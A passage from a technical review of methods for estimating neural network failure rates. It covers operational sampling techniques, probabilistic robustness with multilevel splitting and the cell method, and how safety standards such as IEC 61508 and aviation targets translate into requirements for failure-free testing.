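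The search also cannot select most inputs that occur in use. It skips the many nearby images that the network classifies correctly, and it never reaches images outside the norm ball. A tester who gets 500 failures from 600 attempts therefore cannot estimate θ by multiplying the 83% by a correction factor.

Ranking recorded inputs by surprise and labelling the top 200 also fails, because all other inputs have no chance of being selected. The tester can make the sampling valid by using the scores to set selection probabilities and giving every input some chance. A gradient search could also supply the scores. The tester would run it around each recorded input, select inputs more often where the search succeeds, and label the recorded inputs rather than the altered images.

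### Grouping by confidence

In practice, testers don't know in advance which inputs are hard, but they can use the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, as a substitute. Li and colleagues put the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence in one group, the next 10% in a second and the lowest 10% in a third. They used 20% of the labels on the first group and 40% on each of the others.

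For three digit classifiers with ordinary training, this reduced the variance to between 20% and 38% of that of random sampling. It raised the variance to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling for three networks trained on data with the labels of two digits, such as 7 and 1, swapped.

A short calculation explains the size of this loss. If confidence is unrelated to failure, all three groups have the same failure rate, and the variance relative to random sampling is

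0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

On the badly trained networks, dividing the inputs by confidence worked about as well as dividing them at random. The estimate stays unbiased, but it is less precise than one from a simple random sample. This is a problem because testers most need an estimate when they suspect that the network does not suit its new environment, which is also when its confidence is least trustworthy.

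### Cross-entropy-based sampling

Li and colleagues therefore propose choosing a sample that resembles the whole recording in how it activates the network. They use the last hidden layer, whose outputs the network combines to produce its answer, and divide the output range of each neuron into 20 equal sections. For each neuron, P_S(z) is the share of the whole recording that falls in section z, and P_T(z) is the share of the sample. The method tries to minimise the cross-entropy

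−Σ P_S(z) log P_T(z)

averaged over the neurons. This is lowest when the sample has the same shares as the recording. For example, suppose 70%, 20% and 10% of the recorded inputs fall in three sections of one neuron. A sample of ten inputs divided 7, 2 and 1 has a cross-entropy of 0.80, and one divided 4, 3 and 3 has a cross-entropy of 1.00.

Both samples reach all three sections, so the k-multisection criterion in DeepGauge would score them equally. Li and colleagues show that coverage is a special case of their formula. If one assumes every combination of sections is equally common, minimising the cross-entropy means spreading the sample as evenly as possible. Cross-entropy-based sampling replaces that assumption with the frequencies in the recording.

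The program starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five inputs, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy, and repeats this until it has used up the budget. The tester labels the chosen inputs and estimates the failure rate as the unweighted share that fail.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, including darkened, partly covered and low-resolution images. Their method's estimates had 38% to 71% of the variance of estimates from random sampling, so the method typically needed about half as many labels. The reduction was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate digit classifier.

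Li and colleagues' argument that the estimate is unbiased has a gap, because an input's chance of selection depends on which inputs the program has already picked, and nobody calculates that chance. The plain share of failures among the selected inputs is unbiased only if the matching on neurons does not favour or disfavour failing inputs.

### DeepEST

DeepEST, which Guerriero and colleagues published in 2021, is meant to both find many failures and estimate accuracy with the same labels. It samples adaptively, so the inputs it has already selected affect which ones it selects next.

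The program picks the first input at random. For each later input, it makes a weighted choice with probability 0.8 and a random choice with probability 0.2. The weighted choice uses an auxiliary variable, a score that is available before labelling and may indicate failure. Once the sample contains an input whose score is suspicious enough, such as a confidence below 0.7, weighted choices pick further inputs in proportion to their own scores. This suits failures that occur in clusters. The random choice gives every remaining input a known chance of being picked, at least 0.2 divided by the number of inputs left.

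If the program picks input i with probability q_i at some step, the estimate from that step is

(failures found so far + y_i / q_i) / N

The second term estimates how many failures remain in the pool. The final estimate of θ is the average over all steps. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the program has found ten failures, and the next input also fails. If its chance of selection was 0.001, the step gives (10 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 0.101. If the input looked harmless and had only the minimum chance of about 0.00002, the step gives about 5.0, which is impossible for a probability. In an average over 200 steps, that one failure adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, whereas a failure in a random sample of 200 adds 0.5. DeepEST therefore gives precise estimates only if few failures look harmless.

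Guerriero and colleagues tried four versions. One uses confidence, and two use the likelihood-based and distance-based surprise scores. The fourth multiplies confidence by one minus the distance-based score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to get a probability that the network is right. They tested each version on five image classifiers with 200 labels each and repeated every test 30 times. Each cell in the table gives the average number of failures found, followed by the mean squared error of the estimate relative to random sampling. A relative error below 1 means the estimate is more precise than one from random sampling.

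| Data set | Accuracy | Random | Cross-entropy-based | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9; 1 | 2.2; 1.1 | 44.6; 1.2 | 11.9; 0.13 |
| MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8; 1 | 2.0; 0.40 | 65.1; 1.6 | 24.1; 0.06 |
| CIFAR10 | 93.59% | 12.6; 1 | 13.0; 1.1 | 85.0; 7.2 | 24.9; 2.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 80.66% | 37.9; 1 | 33.8; 0.95 | 106.1; 1.6 | 70.8; 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3; 1 | 55.8; 1.2 | 131.2; 3.3 | 108.7; 1.5 |

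Guerriero and colleagues report finding 5 to 30 times more mispredictions than random sampling at the same sample size. That range applies to the confidence version on the three most accurate networks. On the other two, this version found only two to three times as many. Its estimates were also less precise than those from random sampling on all five networks, for the same reason as when labelling 900 hard inputs in the earlier example.

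The combined version found fewer failures but gave much better estimates on the digits. An error ratio of 0.06 means that random sampling would need about 17 times as many labels to match it. The combined version did worse than random sampling on two of the photograph classifiers. Guerriero and colleagues found that the surprise scores separate failures from correct answers far better on the digits than on the photographs. With only 30 repetitions, chance could explain ratios between about 0.5 and 2, but not the largest differences.

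The results are also less favourable to cross-entropy-based sampling than Li and colleagues' own results. The method was clearly more precise than random sampling on only one of the five networks, and it overestimated accuracy in most cases.

### DeepSample and newer models

In 2024, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo published DeepSample, a comparison of eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers. According to Asgari and colleagues, it found that stratified sampling was often among the most precise methods, and that plain random sampling was frequently near the top too. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the inputs into groups by score, samples each group at random and weights the results, as in the easy/hard example. DeepEST was among the best methods for finding failures but was not competitive for estimating accuracy. Distance-based surprise was the most useful score for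 estimating accuracy, while confidence was the most useful for finding failures.

Asgari and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on newer models. They tested 13 sampling methods with seven scores on 17 language models that other developers had fine-tuned to classify program code. The models had to detect duplicated code, security vulnerabilities or technical debt, meaning code that its developers have marked as needing improvement. The table gives the median error of the estimated accuracy and the number of failures found with 200 labels. The methods in the last two columns use confidence as their score.

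| Task | Random sampling | DeepEST | k-center groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 2.5 points, 41 failures | 5.6 points, 76 failures | 1.9 points, 42 failures |
| Technical debt | 3.4 points, 80 failures | 8.2 points, 102 failures | 2.8 points, 80 failures |
| Vulnerabilities | 3.4 points, 77 failures | 8.5 points, 95 failures | 3.1 points, 76 failures |

The k-center method is a form of stratified sampling, a technique from general statistics. It picks scores as far apart as possible and assigns each input to the nearest one, so inputs with extreme scores get their own groups. This method and a similar one gave the most precise estimates overall. By the variance formula, it reduces the number of labels needed in these three tasks by between about a sixth and two-fifths, but it finds no more failures than random sampling.

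DeepEST finds more failures than random sampling but would need roughly five to six times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. This may be partly because Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST for rare failures, while all but one of the 17 models get about a quarter or more of their inputs wrong. The study supports the earlier finding that a method's rank depends on whether the tester wants to find failures or estimate accuracy. It does not support the earlier finding that random sampling is among the best ways to estimate accuracy, although most of the older methods still did not consistently beat random sampling.

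### Sampling under distribution shift

The inputs a network receives can change after training, and a sampling method that depends on the network's own outputs may then stop working. Zhang and colleagues studied this by mixing the original test data with an equal amount of shifted data, which included corrupted images, adversarial inputs, Android applications from later years, and similar data from other collections. In separate tests, they changed how common each class was.

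Random sampling had the lowest average error in classification, and the ranking of the methods barely changed with the type of shift. This matches the theory, since the variance formula for random sampling contains only θ and n, so a shift affects its precision only by changing θ. When half the digits were adversarial and the network misclassified half of the whole set, the average error of random sampling was 4.0 points, about what the formula gives for samples of 50 to 200.

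Cross-entropy-based sampling had an average error of 22 points on the same digits. On steering angles with adversarial images, its error was 40 points, compared with 4 for random sampling. It did best when only the frequencies of the classes changed, with an error of 1.06 points compared with 1.59. Li and colleagues' own tests of shifted data included no adversarial images. The cause of the large errors is unclear and could be the implementation. But the method's errors are not guaranteed to stay small, because each input's chance of being selected is unknown.

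Zhang and colleagues reported an average error of 22.68 points for DeepEST in classification, much worse than Guerriero and colleagues' results, but they appear to have used the plain share of correct answers in each sample, without DeepEST's weights. For one digit classifier, DeepEST found an average of 38 failures in 125 inputs, a rate of 30%. The true rate was 5.1%, and the reported error of 25.6 points is almost exactly the difference. The 22.68-point average therefore shows the effect of favouring likely failures without applying the weights, and it cannot be used to judge DeepEST's own estimator.

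Even the best method in these comparisons can be too imprecise. On original data, the most accurate digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested had a failure rate of 1.32%, and the estimates from random samples were off by an average of 1.28 percentage points. None of the classifiers that Li, Guerriero, Zhang, Asgari and their colleagues tested had a failure rate below 0.77%. Critical applications need much lower failure rates. At those rates, a sample of a few hundred inputs will usually contain no failures, in which case the tester can only calculate an upper bound on θ.

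## Combining robustness tests with the operational profile

When a sample of recorded inputs contains no failures, a tester can still learn from how the network behaves on altered copies of those inputs, which need no new labels. PGD and similar searches reveal only whether a norm ball contains a failure. To estimate θ, the tester has to measure the fraction of each ball on which the network fails and weight it by how often inputs in use fall in that ball.

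### How much of a norm ball fails

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, see two drawbacks in asking whether a region contains any counterexample. If it does, the answer gives no idea of how robust the network is. If it doesn't, proving so takes too much computation for large networks. They instead estimate the probability that a random input from the region breaks a required property. For a classifier they define

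s(x) = (highest score of any other class) − (score of the original class)

and count x as a failure when s(x) ≥ 0. The tester has to choose how likely each input in the region is. If all points in a norm ball are equally likely, the probability of failure is the share of the ball's volume that fails.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the class stays the same. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, notes that most research on robustness still addresses the worst case.

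Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on four networks, using the ball around one image for each. They used multilevel splitting, described below, to estimate the share of each ball where the network fails. They also ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, and AI2, a formal method that tries to prove that a ball contains no failures.

| Network and radius of the ball | Failing share of the ball | Smallest failing change found | Proof of no failures |
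|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | none |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | none |
| CIFAR10, ordinary training, 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | none |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training, 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | none |

The formal method gives the same answer for all four networks, although random changes cause a failure 42% of the time in one ball and practically never in the others.

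### Multilevel splitting

Plain random sampling can't measure shares as small as these. Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_(K−1))

The program chooses the levels L₁, L₂ and so on as it runs:

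1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the ball and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level at the value of s that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the other 90% and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every input by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares.

If six levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% of the last set fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would find about one such failure in every 3.3 million inputs.

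Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Multilevel splitting got all 500 right, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10 billion inputs per property, and missed 8 of the violations.

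If a ball contains no failures, the levels never reach 0, so the program stops and returns zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen threshold. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the ball has no failures. Webb and colleagues also say the method may not suit a system that faces a capable adversary, for whom the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

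Like other measures of robustness, this one does not account for whether the network is right, because the "original class" is the class the network assigns to the unaltered image.

### The cell method, step by step

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues used a five-step method to estimate θ from such local measurements. They count a prediction as a failure if it differs from the true label, and call correctness by this standard astuteness. They then weight each region by the probability that an input in use falls within it.

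1. **Divide the input space into cells.** The cells must be smaller than the class separation, the minimum distance between differently labelled images, so that all inputs in a cell share one true label. Zhao and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who found that images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the usual radius of a norm ball.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability in use, Q_i.** The assessor fits a density to the recorded inputs by averaging bell curves, as in hierarchical distribution-aware testing, and multiplies its value at the cell's centre by the cell's volume.
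3. **Estimate each cell's failing share, f_i.** The assessor runs the network on random inputs from the cell and counts the answers that differ from the true label.
4. **Add up the products.** The estimate is θ = Σ Q_i f_i.
5. **Calculate an upper bound.** If V stands for the variance of an estimate and all the estimates are independent, then

V[θ] = Σ ( f_i² V[Q_i] + Q_i² V[f_i] + V[Q_i] V[f_i] )

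and the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is θ + 1.96 √V[θ].

The true label in step 3 depends on the data in the cell. If all the data have the same label, the cell takes that label. If the labels differ, Zhao and colleagues cautiously set f_i to 1. Most difficulties come from empty cells. For these, they run the network on random inputs from the cell and use its most frequent prediction as the true label.

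The table shows the method applied to an invented classifier whose inputs fall into only three cells. The assessor tests 10,000 random inputs from each cell. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Cell | Probability in use, Q_i | Failing share, f_i | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.001 (0.0003) | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 (0.02) | 0.010 (0.0010) | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.200 (0.0040) | 0.0200 |

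The products add up to θ = 0.0236. The variance is 4.33 × 10⁻⁶, its square root is 0.0021, and the upper bound is 0.0236 + 1.96 × 0.0021 = 0.0277.

Cell C accounts for 85% of θ, although only 10% of inputs fall there.

About 92% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often inputs fall in cell C, so more records of use would lower the bound considerably, while more runs of the network would barely lower it.

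### Results in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues' running example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a unit square, and the network assigns it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, giving 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also ran tests on two synthetic sets of points, one sparse and one dense, and two sets of images.

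| Data set | Test error | Unweighted average of f_i | Estimated θ | Upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | none |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | none |

In the running example, θ is higher than the unweighted average because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

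Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between θ and the test error to the network's robustness, but this explanation is not enough. They assume that the data follow the operational profile, and if the test set does too, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of θ. An upper bound of 0.0049 on θ then conflicts with the observed error rate of 0.0180.

The vote in empty cells probably explains much of the conflict. Suppose the network places the boundary between red and green slightly too far to the left. It then misclassifies a strip of the square, and most of the small cells in that strip are wrong throughout. If such a cell is empty, every random input in it gets the same wrong label, that label wins the vote, and f_i is 0 instead of 1. Among the empty cells, only those that the network's boundary crosses show any failures. The results fit this explanation, since the test error is almost ten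 times the estimated θ for the sparse points, where more cells should be empty, but only 1.5 times for the dense ones.

The cells that do contain data may also look more reliable than they are, because their labelled points appear to come from the training set, on which the network's error rate was only 0.0005.

### Why the order reverses for images

For images, the estimated θ is higher than the test error, by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR10. Test error is measured only on the unaltered image in each neighbourhood. The cell method also tests many altered copies, and image networks often classify the original correctly but misclassify some of its neighbours. In the two-dimensional examples, nearly all the neighbours of a correctly classified point are also classified correctly.

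The higher figures are realistic only if the altered copies resemble the inputs the network receives in use. If the cameras produced images as clean as those in the CIFAR10 test set, the network would fail on about 8.5% of them, not 23%.

For the digits, the unweighted average is 0.107. Weighting lowers θ to 0.037 because the regions that count as common are more robust than the others. On CIFAR10 the estimated profile is nearly flat, so the weights change little.

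Images have too many pixels for a complete set of cells in pixel space, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each MNIST digit to 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 photograph to 16, and divided these smaller spaces instead. If each of the 8 numbers ranged from −3 to 3, there would still be about 170 trillion cells with sides of 0.1. The researchers tested the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the times they report per cell, testing these one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

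These results therefore describe the network's behaviour on its most common inputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. If the tested digit cells covered 99%, this assumption would raise θ from 0.0365 to 0.0461. But the published results omit the share covered. They also omit the variances, so there is no upper bound for either set of images.

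### The six assumptions

Zhao and colleagues state six assumptions and discuss the weaknesses of each.

The assumption that **the data follow the operational profile** fails for MNIST and CIFAR10, which are benchmarks and not records of actual use. It is the easiest assumption to fix, because estimating the profile requires recorded inputs but no labels.

**The distance between classes exists and can be estimated from the data.** Adding data can shrink the smallest distance found between two classes but never increase it. This distance was 0.0044 for the sparse points and 0.0020 for the dense ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend updating the estimate and dividing the space again when the estimate changes significantly.

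The assumption that **each cell has one true label** is doubtful for images because the cells lie in the compressed space. Riccio and Tonella found that searching in compressed form changed most of the valid house-number images from a 5 into another digit. Some images also have no agreed label. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that when people label the same image differently, no classifier can reduce the error rate to zero.

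The vote depends on the network beating random guessing in every cell. The strip of wrong cells described above violates this condition in the two-dimensional example, and nothing rules out similar regions for images, where almost all cells are empty.

The assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a cell fails for images when rain, glare or blur causes the variation, because these effects don't change pixels independently and evenly. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that the distribution of changes is known. They trained a program to find a distribution of random changes under which a network fails as often as possible. For one CIFAR10 network and changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the class stayed correct in 97.2% of cases under uniform noise, 76.3% under the distribution they found, and none under AutoAttack.

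The failing share rises from 2.8% to 23.7% in balls of the same size, a factor of about 8.5. If the same factor applied in every cell, θ would rise equally. The pessimistic distribution need not resemble real use either, but the comparison shows how much the estimate can depend on an unchecked assumption.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. In the running example, the bell curves have a width of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells get their probabilities from nearly the same data and are likely to share errors. Treating the errors in 62,500 cells as independent makes them cancel out in the calculation, which helps to explain why the upper bound is only 0.2% above the estimate. The assumption did no harm for images, because no bound was calculated for them.

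### Dong and colleagues' extension to images

Dong and colleagues replaced the complete set of cells with a sample of norm balls. They compress the recorded images, estimate the density around each one and convert it back to an image with a norm ball around it. From these balls they draw k at random, measure each failing share f_i by multilevel splitting, and compute

θ = Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i

where the weight w_i comes from the estimated density. The spread of the results between balls gives a variance, so this version also gives an upper bound for images. It requires a seventh assumption, that errors in the individual densities and failing shares are negligible compared with the error from testing only k balls.

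| Network | Test error | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The ordinary digit network has the same test error as the one in the 2021 paper, but its estimated θ is 77 times lower. Such a large difference between two versions of one method is a reason to distrust both estimates.

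The weights may be part of the cause. If the recorded images already follow the operational profile, common kinds of image appear more often among the balls, and weighting them by density counts their frequency a second time. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in a region where 0.1% fail, and 10% in an equally large region where 10% fail. The true θ is 0.0109. Counting the frequencies twice weights the regions 81 to 1 and gives an estimate of 0.0022, about a fifth of the true value. An unweighted average would avoid the double counting. For the ordinary digit network, Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average was higher than the test error, so it was at least about 50 times the weighted estimate.

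The choice of seeds may have lowered the estimates further. The digit results use 70,000 balls, which is also the number of images in MNIST, and the network was trained on 60,000 of those images. If the balls came from the whole collection, most of them surround training images.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. Adversarial training lowered the estimated θ of the underwater vehicle, which inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks. On the robot, which recognises five kinds of traffic sign, it reduced the average detection score on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it reduces ordinary performance this much. A worst-case robustness score alone would not have shown the harm.

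They also tested the method on a decision tree that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 measurements. Their estimate agreed with one from plain sampling of 100,000 inputs. This supports the sampling method, but a simulated comparison can't show whether either estimate matches the error rate on future patients.

### From an error rate to a safety argument

An estimate of θ can't be used to judge safety until someone connects misclassifications to accidents. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through the data passing between components and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. For the underwater vehicle, a misclassification can lead to erratic navigation, which can bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline or wind farm cable.

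They next arrange such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. They use the tree to work backwards from a tolerable risk to a limit on θ. Suppose the vehicle loses its safe distance only if the camera system misclassifies an object and the acoustic guidance also fails, and the guidance fails on one mission in 100. If the operator tolerates one loss of distance in 10,000 missions, misclassification may occur on at most one mission in 100. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but Zhao and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a difficult input is likely to make both channels of a system fail together.

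Dong and colleagues suggest setting the tolerable risk by comparison with human divers or remote operators, but note that data on human performance may be lacking. The final argument is a tree of claims, with the requirement on θ near the bottom. Each assumption of the cell method is a separate claim in the tree, which developers must justify for their own application.

To keep the inputs independent, Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view. Their argument covers only the classification of the object. They leave to future work the corresponding arguments for locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it.

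## How much evidence critical applications require

The limit on θ that an assessor derives from a fault tree depends on how much harm a failure would do and on what else could prevent an accident. Established targets range from one failure in ten demands to one in a billion hours of operation. Stricter targets require the assessor to observe more failure-free operation, and the strictest require more than anyone can observe.

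### Integrity levels and the aviation target

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, has four safety integrity levels. It limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. In the table, the bands for failure on demand are from a technical document by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and the hourly limits are from Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

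| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁸ |

A classifier that reads traffic signs all day would be subject to the hourly limits. Suppose each vehicle in the motorway fleet passes 100 signs an hour and every misreading is dangerous. With θ = 0.02, a vehicle has two dangerous failures an hour, which is 200,000 times the limit for level 1. To meet that limit, the network would need a θ of 10⁻⁷.

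Civil aviation is stricter still. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reports that engineers usually translate this into a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this demand is not extravagant, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

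Nuclear protection systems have less strict targets. The 1993 paper cites British guidelines under which assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

### What the standards ask of software

Under IEC 61508, software inherits the integrity level of the safety function it helps carry out. The standard recommends development methods for each level, but it does not require anyone to show that the finished software meets the corresponding failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because the software necessarily inherits the numerical requirement too. They know of very few cases in which a developer has shown an assessor that the software meets that requirement.

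The aviation guideline DO-178B gives no numerical target for software errors, because the available methods of estimating them were not trusted. It relies on the development process and on code coverage. For the most critical software, its successor DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Such coverage reveals little about a neural network.

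Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Few data exist on how reliable the products of a given process are, and even good data would only give an average. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects and the assessor has no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

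Statistical testing has a smaller place in these standards. Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508 describes how to assess existing software from operational experience. The calculation holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, so the operational profile is essential. The annex recommends the approach in particular for operating systems and compilers. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, takes that recommendation as a sign that the annex needs revising.

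Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, expects that standards will not make a measured failure rate an explicit objective, because measuring it is impractical for some systems. A developer who could measure the failure rate but does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how assessors combine these kinds of evidence. Littlewood describes its main part as a 100,000-line program, with a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup. The assessors had evidence about the development process, an unusually large automated analysis of the code, and extensive tests. The analysis could not handle some of the more complex code. The tests were not a statistically representative sample of operational demands, so the assessors could not calculate a failure probability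 from them. The experts agreed that the evidence did not support the original target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but did support 10⁻³. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that 10⁻³ was enough.

### The failure-free test bound

A sample without failures can still support a claim about θ. A network passes n independent tests from the operational profile with probability (1 − θ)^n, and the assessor wants this to be at most a small chance α for a network that misses the target:

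(1 − θ)^n ≤ α

Here θ is the target and 1 − α the confidence level. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − θ), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − θ)

The table applies this to the upper limits of the four levels for failure on demand.

| Target for θ | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻¹ (level 1) | 29 | 44 |
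| below 10⁻² (level 2) | 299 | 459 |
| below 10⁻³ (level 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 10⁻⁴ (level 4) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An assessor needs about 3/θ error-free tests to claim with 95% confidence that a network's failure probability is below a small value θ, and about 4.6/θ to claim it with 99% confidence. By the same formula, if a network classifies 10,000 images without an error, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, provided that the images are representative of those it will receive in use.

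This procedure allows no failures. An assessor who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the claim that θ is below 10⁻³.

The test also rejects many networks that meet the target. A network with θ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, twice as good as required, passes all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs a network about ten times better than the target, and even that network is rejected a quarter of the time.

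Tests at this scale are possible for a protection system. Littlewood reports that engineers tested the Sizewell software on about 46,000 demands as part of the statistical testing that followed its licensing.

### When the bound applies

Ladkin and Littlewood list strict conditions for this calculation. The failure probability must stay constant, each result must be independent of earlier ones, and the assessor must notice every failure without raising false alarms. The inputs in future use must also have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. For example, a special combination of inputs switches some industrial software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records will usually leave out such periods. If a new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even if all other inputs are distributed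 as before.

Their examples also include a client with a log of 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system. Although the log seems more than long enough for level 3, they can't see how the client could show that future input sequences will follow the same distribution. An operating system remembers earlier inputs, so everything between switching it on and off counts as a single input, and such a long sequence will hardly ever recur exactly.

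Hidden dependencies can also invalidate a record. The developers of one program had tried to make sure that it did not use satellite navigation signals, and they assured its assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The condition that failures are noticed is particularly hard to meet for neural networks. If labellers overlook half of the failures, 2,995 tests without a recorded failure support only a θ below 2 × 10⁻³, instead of 10⁻³. Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about three times in 2,995 tests and has only a 5% chance of finishing with no recorded failures.

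Littlewood explains that a bad repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests run since the last change. A team that retrains its classifier every month therefore has one month to collect evidence on each version. Evidence about the old network could still inform a judgement about the new one, but it no longer counts towards the bound.

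### The limit on what testing can establish

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider one of the strictest targets, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli call systems with failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliable" and conclude that testing can't establish such rates.

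They also examine three ways around the limit, one of which is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves during debugging. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the program ran ten times a second, the flight target would correspond to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend reaches that value after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

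Data that Littlewood and Strigini published in 1993 show the same effect in a command and control system with much lower reliability. After 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 repairs, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 repairs, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable, because debugging tends to first remove the faults that cause failures most often.

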